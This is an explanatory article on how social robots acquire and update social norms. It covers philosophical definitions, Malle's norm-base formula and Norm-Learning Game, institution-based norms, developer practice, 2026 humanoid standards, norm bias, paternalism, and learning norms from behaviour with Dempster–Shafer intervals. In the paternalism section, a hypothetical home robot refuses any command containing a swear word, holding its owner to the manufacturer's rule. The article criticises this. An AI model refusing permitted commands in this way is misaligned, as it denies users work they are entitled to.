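# Where social robots get their social norms and how those norms are kept current

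## What a social norm is, and what it means to teach one to a robot

A social robot is designed to give the impression that it understands and responds to human social behaviour. Engineers have built such robots to receive visitors, keep people company and assist nurses. In any of these roles, people expect the robot to follow the rules they follow with one another, such as waiting in line, speaking quietly near a sick person and not touching strangers. Researchers call these rules social norms. A social norm is a rule for a given situation that enough members of a group follow and expect one another to follow.

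A two-armed robot at the front desk of an office building can greet a visitor by holding out a hand, bowing, or pressing its palms together. Each greeting is correct in some places. The robot did not learn which one to use by growing up among people, so it depends on a rule that somebody wrote or that some process extracted from records of human behaviour. A few years later, visitors may greet each other differently, and then somebody or something has to change the rule. For any such robot, we therefore need to know where its norms come from and who or what changes them when people change.

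### Expectations and attitudes

A robot's sensors cannot detect a social norm the way they detect a chair. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that if all but one person vanished, chairs would remain but norms would not, because norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them.

*The Grammar of Society* (Bicchieri, 2006) names four conditions for a social norm. People know that a rule exists and applies to their situation (contingency). They believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation). They believe that enough others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). And they prefer to follow it on condition that both expectations hold (a conditional preference). The last condition separates norms from habits. Bicchieri brushes her teeth in the morning whatever her neighbours do,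 so toothbrushing is a habit, however many people share it. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority, so that preference is conditional.

*Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, defines norms by attitudes instead. A principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of members hold the matching normative attitude (roughly, they approve of following the principle and disapprove of breaking it) and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), accountability is the distinctive feature of this account, in that a norm puts people in a position to praise and blame one another.

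The two accounts usually pick out the same rules, but they can differ when people misjudge each other. Bicchieri cites a study from Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If they had all turned such couples away to conform, this would have been what social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because they think the others support it. Bicchieri's account would count this as a norm because the expectations were in place, while the wording of Brennan and his co-authors would not, because hardly any of the landlords held the attitude. Someone surveying a community on a robot's behalf can therefore get opposite answers depending on whether they ask what other people expect or what the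 respondent personally approves of.

### A definition that a robot can store

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his collaborators in robotics wanted a definition whose parts a computer could hold as values. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not to perform an action in a given context. They attach two provisos: enough members demand of each other, to some degree, that they follow the instruction, and enough members do follow it. As a formula:

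N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

The table fills in the five slots for the norm "be quiet in the library". The two numbers are illustrative; a designer would have to measure the real values.

| Slot | Meaning | "Be quiet in the library" |
|---|---|---|
| S | The community | People who use the town library |
| C | The context | In the reading room, during opening hours |
| A | The action | Keeping one's voice to a whisper |
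| D_f | The deontic operator (prescribe, permit or prohibit) with its force, from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for permission to +1 for the strongest prescription | +0.8 |
| P | Prevalence, the share of the community that in fact follows the norm | 0.9 |

The context slot is hard to fill. Malle and colleagues give the example of a nursing robot with the norm "be quiet in a patient's room". The robot also needs a norm for when the patient asks it a question, and another for when it brings medication and ought to announce itself. These norms seem contradictory until the robot can tell these situations apart. In Malle's surveys, most of the prescriptions people listed for one place were not listed for any other.

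A robot could also store the same library norm as a prohibition, with talking aloud valued at −0.8. A prohibition only rules out an action, whereas a prescription specifies what to do, so a robot with only the ban on talking aloud has no rule against playing music.

Stored norms from different projects can't be compared directly if they use different scales. An earlier paper, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), uses a deontic value that runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). A value of 0.3 is a mild prescription on the later scale but lies on the prohibited side of the earlier one.

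Force and prevalence occupy separate slots because one can change without the other. Malle and colleagues point out that when a community is changing, demand sometimes stays strong even though fewer people comply. In the library, half the readers might now take phone calls at their desks while still glaring at anyone else who does. A robot that learned only from behaviour would start to speak louder, while one that learned only from complaints would keep whispering. Nearly everyone can also follow a rule with only modest demand behind it if they benefit from following it.

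The prevalence of a norm can be hard to observe. Bicchieri retells Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. The norm of returning favours governed their behaviour, but an observer would rarely have seen anyone return a favour.

The number of followers that counts as "enough" isn't fixed either. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2017) describes the threshold as typically a majority, but says it may vary with the norm and the community.

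On this account, teaching a robot a norm means giving it such an entry and the means to use it. The robot has to recognise the context from what its cameras and microphones record. Its planning software has to weigh the force of the norm against the robot's task and against other norms, so that it reaches its goal while keeping the total weight of the norms it violates as low as possible. For example, it would break the silence of the reading room to warn of a fire. A robot whose model learned from examples may have no separate entry for the library. In that case, the norm is spread across the model's parameters, and the five slots serve as a checklist of what the training had to get right. Either way, the norm is part of the robot's norm base, the stored set of norms that a robot consults or has been trained to follow.

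An entry in the norm base is only a representation of a norm. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil accept that a person can follow an illusory norm, one that others neither follow nor expect anyone to follow. A robot can do the same, because an entry can have values in all five slots even if no community has the norm it describes.

### Preferences, conventions, values and laws

Many people take milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so Malle and colleagues count it as a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and insist that others do. In the formula, milk in coffee has a high P but a D_f of about zero. Software that learns from frequency alone will therefore confuse preferences with norms.

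The greeting at the front desk is harder to classify. Bicchieri treats bowing, shaking hands and joining the palms as conventions, which she distinguishes from social norms. People who greet in the wrong way look uncouth, but they harm only themselves, and others have little reason to punish them. She reserves "social norm" for rules that arise where individual and group interests can conflict, as they do over paying one's share. Malle and his co-authors use the term more broadly and list returning an offered handshake among their examples of norms. The broader usage suits robotics because a reception robot has to get the greeting right whether the rule is called a convention or a norm.

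Values such as honesty, fairness and loyalty are ideals that many different actions can serve, while a norm specifies one action in one context. Norms often express what people value, but working out a norm from a value takes local knowledge. For example, a robot instructed to be respectful would still need to know the local custom to decide whether to bow.

Social norms differ from laws in how they begin, how they are enforced and how they end. A state establishes a law explicitly and specifies whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it. Social norms, as Bicchieri describes them, are often unspoken, nobody can usually say when they began, and the penalties are gossip, ridicule or exclusion. Some norms carry no penalty at all, so a robot cannot rely on seeing people punished to learn the norms. How norms end matters more for keeping a robot up to date, because norms have no equivalent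 of a legislature repealing a law on a known date and publishing the new text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's argument that there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose, but adds that norms can collapse suddenly, as the acceptance of smoking in public without asking did.

### Common norms and justified norms

These definitions concern only what people do, believe or demand, so a norm doesn't have to be fair, useful or right to meet them. Bicchieri thinks people overlook this because they have an ingrained tendency to conclude that what exists must be good. In her view, the rights and obligations people feel a norm gives them rest only on the long habit of acting in a certain way and expecting others to do the same.

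A norm is justified if good reasons support it, whether or not most people follow it, and flawed if people follow it despite good reasons against it. One of Bicchieri's examples of a flawed norm is honour killing, the murder of a woman by relatives who believe she has dishonoured the family. In communities that practise it, people expect it of each other and shun families that refuse, so it meets the definitions of a social norm as fully as silence in a library does.

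She also shows how such a norm can persist when everyone would be better off without it. She ranks four outcomes for a single member of the community, from best to worst: nobody follows the code, everybody follows it, only this member follows it, and everybody except this member follows it. When everyone else follows the code, a member who follows it gets the second-best outcome and a member who refuses gets the worst. So no one abandons it alone, even though everyone would prefer that nobody followed it. A norm's survival is therefore poor evidence of its merit. Corruption is an example on a larger scale, since it can bring a society close to collapse without people giving it up.

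Malle and colleagues describe norms as rules that people follow for the benefit of the community. They want a robot to act on a norm even when it cannot predict the outcome, on the assumption that the community has found the outcome acceptable. That assumption is sensible for queueing and whispering. But the formula has no term for benefit, so a discriminatory rule would be stored in the norm base in the same format as a harmless one. People disagree about who should decide which common norms are justified, and by what standard.

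### How a taught norm can be wrong

The reception robot can make a plain error and learn a rule that nobody holds, but its norms can also go wrong in four other ways.

- **The norm belongs to another group.** The designers shake hands, so the robot offers its hand to everyone, including visitors whose communities greet without touching. The entry is accurate for the designers and has the wrong S for these visitors.
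- **The norm is outdated.** An outdated norm is one that the robot still follows after its community has dropped it. Gendered forms of address that passed without comment when someone compiled the robot's phrases may now offend the people who hear them.
- **The norm is transient.** A transient norm holds for a short time, such as during an emergency, and then lapses. In the spring of 2020 many people in Europe stopped shaking hands and kept about two metres apart. A robot that missed the change would have put visitors at risk, and a robot that learned it as permanent would still be backing away from them.
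- **The norm is current but flawed.** Suppose that when a man and a woman arrive together, the staff always address the man first, and everyone has come to expect it. A robot that does likewise has every slot right.

Better information about the community can in principle fix the first three faults, but not the last, where the information is already correct and the norm itself is at fault.

Robots get their norms in two broad ways. Some are curated rules, which people select, write down and approve for the robot. Others are learned from social data: what people do around the robot, how they correct it, or what they have written. People can inspect a curated rule, and a manager can remove it, but it reflects the people who chose it and does not change until somebody edits it. Learned norms can follow a community more closely, including its passing habits and prejudices. Prohibitions are also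 hard to learn by observation. Bicchieri notes that when people obey a prohibition, the forbidden act usually does not occur, so an onlooker cannot tell whether a rule or something else explains its absence.

A robot's makers can combine the routes. Malle and colleagues consider a full written specification too cumbersome and observation alone misleading. They propose a hybrid in which researchers first survey the community to compile a starting set of norms, and community members then correct the actions that the robot proposes. They had not fully tested the proposal when they published it in 2020.

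## Rules compiled by designers, experts and communities

The hybrid that Malle and colleagues propose begins with a list of norms that people compile before the robot meets anyone. These people have to decide whose norms to collect, question the people who hold them, and turn the answers into entries that software can use. Malle and colleagues describe this work stage by stage, using a robot that assists hospital nurses as their main example.

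### From a survey to a working norm base

The designers start by specifying the community and the robot's role. A robot that carries medication to patients needs different norms from one that entertains visitors in the lobby of the same hospital. The designers then collect norms for each place the robot will enter. They would run surveys, consult hospital manuals and nursing training materials, and interview the people the robot will affect. Malle and colleagues call the result the Starting Norm Base. They expect it to be incomplete and leave later stages to fill the gaps.

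Researchers tried two ways of eliciting norms. For one study, they recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw four pictures from a set of eight scenes, including a library, a restaurant, a boardroom, a beach and a cave. Participants had up to 60 seconds per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". Two research assistants then merged answers with the same meaning, so that "read" and "read books" counted as one norm.

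Participants named an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. They agreed on only a few norms. On average, 77% named a scene's most common prescription, but agreement fell to about a fifth or less by the tenth. The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene and checked how many recurred in other scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 prohibitions.

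In the other study, 100 participants were asked to recognise norms instead of recalling them. They saw a scene and 14 actions, seven from that scene's list and seven from the lists for other scenes. They pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed or, in another condition, prohibited. Nearly everyone accepted the scene's own prescriptions, but they also accepted about half of those from other scenes. With prohibitions, participants were slower and distinguished less clearly between the scene's own norms and the others.

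Malle and colleagues regard the agreement scores from free listing as too low, because people list only the norms that come to mind within a minute. Recognition probably overstates agreement, since many rules sound reasonable once somebody suggests them. If a designer sent nurses a ready-made checklist, the nurses might approve rules that none of them would have demanded. It would be safer to let them list norms freely first, and then test the list with norms from other places mixed in as decoys.

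The results suggest that writing rules in advance takes a lot of work. If few prescriptions carry over between places, designers need a new list for each place. The robot needs these lists because people think of prescriptions first when they enter a room and will expect the robot to follow them. Prohibitions carry over more often, so designers could write some of them once for a whole building. But participants listed fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less, so a survey is more likely to miss one. The 87.5% figure may overstate the work, because the study compared places as different as a cave and a boardroom but none as similar as two hospital wards.

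An online panel also differs from the community where a robot will work. People on Mechanical Turk can say what a customer does in a restaurant, but they may never have worked in the hospital where the robot will carry medication. The questions were also about people, and some norms for people don't apply to robots. A robot in a restaurant, for example, is not supposed to eat. Malle and colleagues estimate a norm's prevalence from the share of participants who say it fits a scene, but people can say this of a norm they no longer follow.

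Designers can also use surveys to set a norm's deontic force. In other studies by the group, people largely agreed on how to rank words by strength, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". A nurse could therefore grade a norm with one of these words, and the designers could convert it to a number.

The next stage is to connect the norms to the software that plans the robot's actions. Malle and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a choice problem as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The software looks for the policy, a choice of action for every state, that brings the highest total reward. If the only reward is for delivering a pill quickly, the robot will enter the patient's room without speaking.

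To prevent this, they put speed and manners on the same scale by making efficiency a norm with a mild force of, say, 0.3. If "announce yourself" has a force of 0.7, entering silently carries a penalty of 0.7, while pausing to announce itself carries at most 0.3, so the robot pauses. The robot gets no reward for keeping norms, because it could then accumulate unlimited reward just by not bumping into things. It consults only the norms for its current context and treats any action without an entry there as irrelevant. If the survey misses an action that people would object to, the planner therefore applies no penalty to it.

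Members of the community then correct the robot in what Malle and colleagues call a Norm-Learning Game. In the simplest version, which uses only text, a teacher tells the system where it is and gives it a task, such as taking Ms. Jones's medication to her room. The system proposes a series of actions, and the teacher may have to tell it that it has mistaken the context or add a missing norm, such as asking the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication. If the system plans to walk through an open door before announcing itself, the teacher tells it that announcing itself matters more. Since nobody can come to harm, the system can propose forbidden actions and learn that they are forbidden, which it could rarely do by watching well-behaved people.

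Later versions move the game into virtual reality and require the system to recognise the context itself. Designers send a physical robot into the hospital only when these trials show that it follows the norms reliably. They then have the separate task of keeping the rules up to date.

### Writing norms once for many places

If almost every place needs its own prescriptions, designers have good reason to reuse whatever they can. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, separate a set of norms from the place where people or robots apply it. They call the set an institution, a term that social scientists use for the "rules of the game" in a society. Formally, an institution has four parts:

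I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

In football, the artifacts (Arts) include the ball, the field and the goals. The roles include goalkeeper and referee, and the acts include attacking and defending. A norm combines these elements with a qualifier such as "must", "must not", "inside" or "before". For example, must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)) means that a buyer must pay using some form of payment. Other norms limit how many agents can hold a role.

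The institution does not mention any particular robot or room. A separate mapping, which Tomic and his co-authors call a grounding, assigns roles to agents, acts to behaviours and artifacts to objects. Children in a meadow can ground football by using two trees as goalposts. Software then checks that everyone in a role can do what it requires and that the course of events satisfies every norm. In one example, a small humanoid robot gives a woman named Sally cash and receives a battery, and the software accepts this as a trade. In another version, Sally hands the cash back, and the check fails because the grounding does not count cash as goods.

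They also tried the system on a children's game in their laboratory. A runner has to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word that begins with each, while a catcher gives chase. They planned the game for two robots, then put a child in the runner's role by changing that part of the grounding, without changing the norms. This showed that the norms were portable, but it did not test whether people found the robot's behaviour appropriate.

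A follow-up paper, *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), used norms in this format to train robots by trial and error. The software labels the robot's behaviour as fulfilling a norm, violating it or neither, and turns the labels into rewards. People still write the norms, but they do not have to program each action or design each reward by hand.

For the robot at the front desk, the norm "greet the visitor" could stay the same everywhere, while the grounding specifies a handshake in one building and a bow in another. But a grounding only translates a norm, and the norm itself may not hold in the new place. One example in the 2018 paper is a norm that the customer pays before the waiter serves the food. This holds at many fast-food counters but not in most restaurants with table service, so a designer who reused the institution there would carry over the wrong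 norm. The format also has no way to represent deontic force. A course of events either satisfies all the norms or fails, so the robot cannot deliberately commit a small breach to avoid a serious one. Tomic and colleagues left open what a robot should do when two institutions apply at once, as when children play a game at school.

### Developers as the people who choose

Even when a community supplies the norms, developers decide whom to ask, which scenes to show them and how to word the questions. Developers often choose the norms as well. *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023) examines how they make these decisions. Tanqueray spent a week observing the online 2021 conference on human-robot interaction and interviewed three developers for one to two hours each.

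All three said the only law or guideline they knew of that might inform their designs was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One joked that his robot had a button because of the law, and that he did not know why. Another compared herself to a doctor, but without the strict regulations that guide doctors. At the conference, one team presented its work with BS 8611, a British standard on ethical robot design. The team had found that the standard matched neither the way roboticists work nor users' ideas of an ethical robot.

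Without outside rules, the developers relied on one another. They borrowed solutions from conference papers and shared code, and one interviewee tried out her robots on her colleagues, more so during the pandemic. For knowledge of other fields, they went to the people or institutions they thought were right. A team working on robots for children in hospital first asked medical professionals what they needed, then showed them a prototype. It also asked children for their opinion. Tanqueray and Larsson worry that this habit favours powerful institutions. They use the term "privilege hazard", from the book *Data Feminism*, for the difficulty privileged people have in recognising oppression.

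Some developers used their position to oppose a norm. One presenter had programmed a robot to argue or reply aggressively when abused, to challenge expectations about gender. Whether developers copy the norms around them or resist them, they are choosing for other people. Tanqueray and Larsson acknowledge that three interviews and one conference can't show how common these habits are.

### Standards for humanoid robots in 2026

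Formal standards could relieve individual developers of some of these choices, but by the end of 2026 few standards covered how a humanoid robot should behave around people. The professional body IEEE had a study group of more than 60 people examine what standards humanoids need. The group's report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), has a chapter on human-robot interaction, and according to the trade publication The Robot Report, interaction is one of three areas where the group wants new standards. In his slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group's leader, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, calls the report a roadmap, not a standard.

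In June 2026 IEEE approved work on its *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which is to cover robots in homes, schools and other places with children. The risks it lists include emotional dependency, confusion between a robot and a human caregiver, and "normative shaping". The standard is not yet finished. Another working group, HRI4Humanoids, asks experts about distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gesture, voice and timing in its questionnaire *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*. Whether a greeting succeeds depends on these details. They differ between communities, but the group is mainly seeking people with professional expertise.

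IEEE is also preparing guidance on running studies with human participants, which could improve norm surveys. Bagchi's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) said the volunteers writing it planned to submit it for publication that year. The International Organization for Standardization is working on a standard for robots that fall over when they lose power, and ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* gives May 2028 as the target date. That standard covers physical safety and does not address manners.

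China has gone furthest towards binding rules. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reported a national framework with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. In December 2026 the industry ministry announced a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, to be drafted within 18 months. According to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), robots will have to disclose what they are when switched on and have a button that immediately turns off their emotional mode. They must not lead users into emotional dependence, and must get a person's active confirmation before physical contact in intimate interactions.

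Most of these rules, such as the one requiring an off switch for emotion, are specific to robots, so somebody has to devise them; a survey of human norms would not have produced them. The drafters include public bodies and universities, but also UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, which make the robots that the standard will restrict. 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* reports that the ministry will also consult the public.

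### Norm bias

A list can describe its compilers' norms accurately and still be wrong for other people the robot serves. Suppose a company in western Europe asks service workers what a receptionist should do. Most of them are Christian or not religious, and they agree that visitors should uncover their faces when entering a workplace. The robot then asks everyone to do so, including a Muslim woman who wears a niqab, a veil that covers the face, although nobody surveyed meant to exclude her. The rule should not affect a woman who wears a hijab, which covers the hair and neck and leaves the face visible, but a robot whose vision software confused the two garments would ask her too.

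Critics call this norm bias. The usual remedy is a more inclusive panel, but random selection does not guarantee one. If 2% of visitors wear a niqab, a random panel of 20 visitors has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Even if one takes part and objects, she makes up only 5% of the panel. In the listing study by Malle and colleagues, an average of about 15% or more of participants named even the tenth most common norms. A designer who kept only the ten most common answers would probably discard hers.

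Designers therefore have to seek out the people a rule is likely to burden and record their answers separately. They can then write a local variant of the rule or add an exception to its entry. Malle and colleagues hope that the Norm-Learning Game will help too, because the system could point out inconsistencies in the teachers' feedback and prompt them to reflect on their biases. But that works only if the teachers disagree. If they all take uncovered faces for granted, the system will have no inconsistencies to point out.

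### Paternalism

Another objection is that even a broader panel still decides for everyone else. People who compile a list tend to choose norms they think are good for users, and the robot may then hold users to them. This is paternalism, interference with a person's choices for that person's own good. In the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill, adults may make choices that others consider foolish as long as they do not harm anyone else. For example, a home robot that refuses any command containing a swear word makes its owner follow the manufacturer's preferred rule of politeness.

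The objection is much stronger when a norm restricts the user than when it restricts only the robot. A robot that whispers in the library leaves the readers free to talk. The reason for the rule also matters. If the home robot refuses to respond to swearing because the children in the house would pick it up, the rule protects other people, which Mill's principle allows. A robot that stands in for a nurse and orders a patient to lose weight is usually not protecting anyone else, and the patient may find it hard to ignore a machine that appears to have the hospital's authority.

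The planned Chinese rule on emotional dependence is harder to judge because it could deny some adults a kind of companionship they want. But a company that designs a robot to make people dependent also interferes with their choices, so the rule might protect their freedom more than it limits it.

Letting users change the settings is the most direct answer to the charge of paternalism. The owner of the home robot could turn off the rule about swearing, and a patient could tell a hospital robot not to mention diet. Settings work less well in shared spaces, where a patient who prefers loud conversation can keep another awake. The manufacturer also still decides which settings exist and what their defaults are.

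Few visitors to a front desk will adjust a robot's settings, so a company may want the robot to choose the right variant itself. If it guesses each visitor's group from her face, clothes or accent, tailoring becomes stereotyping. The guess can be wrong, and even when it is right, a norm describes only what a group generally does and expects, so the visitor may act differently. For example, a robot that withheld its hand from every woman in a headscarf would insult those who shake hands.

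The robot can avoid much of this by responding to what visitors do. It could begin with a spoken welcome and a nod, and offer its hand only to a visitor who holds out hers. The company could drop the request about face coverings. If it needs to confirm who someone is, a member of staff can do that in private.

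## Learning norms from the people around the robot

If a reception robot offers its hand only to visitors who hold out theirs, it is reacting to one person at a time. To learn a norm, it would also have to record what visitors do, find a rule that explains their behavior, and apply that rule to the next visitor. A robot that can do this while it works can learn norms directly from the people who hold them, including some that no survey listed.

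### What people do, say, rate and sanction

Ordinary behaviour is the most plentiful evidence, because people produce it without trying to teach anyone. The robot records who did what and where, then looks for a rule that explains the pattern. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) proposes that people infer norms by treating them as constraints that everyone in a situation shares, while desires differ from person to person. Suppose ten people cross a lobby to different doors, and all ten walk around a rug that lies on the shortest path. With no norm and an even chance of each person stepping on the rug, all ten would avoid it only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), whereas a norm against stepping on it would make the pattern much more likely.

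Bicchieri describes an onlooker who cannot tell why nobody performs a forbidden act. The absence is more informative when the act would have been the easiest thing to do. If people walk around a rug when crossing it would be easier, a robot may infer a norm against stepping on it, but they may be avoiding it because it is slippery. Behaviour also helps the robot estimate how common a practice is, but provides little evidence of how strongly it is required or forbidden, and people sometimes follow norms they do not endorse.

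People can also tell the robot what to do. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug when someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can use the sentence and the action it interrupted to record that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. It can then apply that reason to Casey's other things. But instructions usually leave something out. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it. An instruction also comes from one person, who may present a private preference as everyone's rule. In a hospital, the day staff who talk to the robot most would supply most of its norms, and patients who rarely speak to it would have to accept them.

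Rating the robot takes less effort than explaining a norm. A teacher scores each action, and the robot records the score with the action and the situation. It infers that highly rated actions are appropriate in that situation. A low score doesn't specify what the robot should have done instead, and the robot may attribute it to the wrong behavior. If a nurse gives a poor rating as the robot leaves a patient's room, she may object to its noise, its slowness or the fact that it went in at all. Some teachers also praise a poor action because it improves on the last attempt.

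People give ratings to teach, but they sanction one another whether or not a learner is watching. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm, such as a frown, a scolding or exclusion. The robot records who was sanctioned and what that person had just done, and infers that the act broke a norm. This can separate norms from common preferences, since people don't scold someone for drinking coffee without milk. But sanctions often come without an explanation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) lists silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation among the usual forms, and none of these identifies the offence. People also sanction unequally. If the staff hush teenagers but never managers, the robot may learn that only teenagers have to be quiet.

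### Storing uncertainty as an interval

A robot that has heard from three people should be less certain than one that has heard from three hundred, even if the same share of each group gave the same answer. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, therefore attach an interval [α, β] to each norm. The lower number, α, is the weight of the evidence for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. The gap between them is the weight not yet assigned to either side.

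In their library example, "one must be quiet" has the interval [0.9, 1], which means strong support and little doubt. "Talking is forbidden" has [0.3, 0.6], which means weaker support and more doubt. A robot with no evidence starts from [0, 1], while an evenly split community would have an interval close to [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either.

Evidence about a norm can come from people or from objects. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes a newcomer to a library who sees somebody eating in an armchair despite a sign that forbids food. The paper's format treats the eater and the sign as separate sources, and designers can give each its own weight.

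The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that lets part of each source's weight stay undecided. Suppose a robot wants to know whether phone calls are prohibited in a hospital waiting room. A nurse says they are, and the robot gives her answer a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.4 undecided. A porter who learned this independently agrees, and the robot gives his answer a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 undecided. Under Dempster's rule, the theory's classic way of combining sources, the two undecided weights are multiplied, so 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 stays undecided and "prohibited" gets the remaining 0.88.

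Then a visitor says that calls are permitted, with a weight of 0.5. The robot multiplies each earlier weight by each new one:

| | Visitor: permitted (0.5) | Visitor: undecided (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence: prohibited (0.88) | Contradiction: 0.44 | Prohibited: 0.44 |
| Earlier evidence: undecided (0.12) | Permitted: 0.06 | Undecided: 0.06 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory weight and divides the other entries by the remaining total, 0.56. This gives about 0.79 for prohibited, 0.11 for permitted and 0.11 for undecided (the sum exceeds 1 because of rounding). The interval for "prohibited" is [0.79, 0.89]. These results don't show that almost half of the combined weight was contradictory.

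Sarathy and colleagues use a variant called evidence filtering, which deals differently with conflict. It takes a weighted average of the old value and the new answer:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × answer, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

The same formula updates β. In the full algorithm, the last term is a conditional belief calculated from all of a source's answers about that context. For a plain answer about one norm, this term is 1 if the source supports the norm and 0 if they reject it. With the three example weights as p₂, the interval for "prohibited" goes from [0, 1] to [0.6, 1] after the nurse, [0.88, 1] after the porter and [0.44, 0.50] after the visitor. The final interval is narrow and near the middle, as it should be after several conflicting answers.

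But unlike Dempster's rule, the average depends on the order of the answers. If the visitor had spoken first, the same three answers would have produced [0.88, 0.94]. A large p₂ gives the latest speaker the most influence, so designers have to decide how quickly new evidence should displace an old norm.

The team tested the algorithm on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The agents learned from people's answers to an online survey about which actions were permitted in each place, not from watching people. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the door. In the survey, 42% of people said talking was permitted in the library, and everyone said it was permitted in the boardroom. For talking in the library, the agent that knew its location ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64], which includes 0.42. The other agent counted some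 boardroom answers as evidence about the library and ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is entirely above 0.42. The extra answers also narrowed its interval, so it was more certain even though it was less accurate.

### When informants copy one another

Dempster's rule assumes that the informants are independent. Suppose the nurse wrongly believed that phone calls were prohibited, and four trainees learned the rule from her. The robot asks all five, gives each a weight of 0.6, and arrives at 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 for "prohibited". The weighted average gives the same lower bound. But the robot has counted one piece of evidence, with a weight of 0.6, five times.

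The error makes the robot hard to correct. If a ward manager who knows the rule says that calls are permitted, also with a weight of 0.6, Dempster's rule still leaves "prohibited" at about 0.97. If the robot had counted the nurse and her trainees as one informant, "prohibited" and "permitted" would each be at about 0.38, and the robot would have reason to ask again. Designers can lower the weight of a source, but the algorithm does not track who learned from whom. A robot could ask people how they learned a rule, though they may not remember.

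Copied answers do less damage when a robot is learning norms than when it is learning facts. If the trainees act on what the nurse told them and scold people for making phone calls, the waiting room has a norm against phone calls, however it began. The robot gets the norm wrong if the trainees only repeat what they heard and don't follow it, or if it applies one group's answer to the whole hospital.

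### Three systems from 2018 to 2022

Tan and his co-authors at Yale faced a form of the same problem in their own system. It guessed who owned an object from the object's position, its colour and who had last handled it, and also inferred ownership from people's corrections. Training the guesses on these inferences would have made the system overconfident, so they used the guesses to inform the inferences but not the reverse.

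The system ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot, and learned norms from corrections that each forbade or allowed one action on one object. When someone forbade an action that no rule covered, the system began with a rule that forbade the action on everything. It then added conditions, such as "if somebody owns the object", until the rule covered the forbidden object and as few allowed ones as possible. If a person later allowed something that a rule forbade, the system narrowed the rule. In one demonstration, a person forbade Baxter to pick up three owned blocks and let it pick up an unowned one. Baxter then refused to pick up another owned block.

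A correction can mean either that the robot lacks a norm or that it has misjudged who owns the object. Tan and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide which was the case. The software looked for new norms only if its current ones conflicted with more than 10% of the permissions people had given. Otherwise, it revised its estimate of who owned what.

In simulations with 20 blocks and three possible owners, the researchers told the system to throw everything away and corrected each mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a system that learned nothing. On a task of collecting the blocks, where the norms put fewer blocks off limits, the learning system again averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for the other. The system learned quickly from 20 examples, but it chose among a handful of actions and conditions its designers had supplied. It also trusted whatever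 people claimed, so a false claim would have worked as well as a true one. In another demonstration, Baxter refused to throw away one user's object until a second user claimed to be its only owner.

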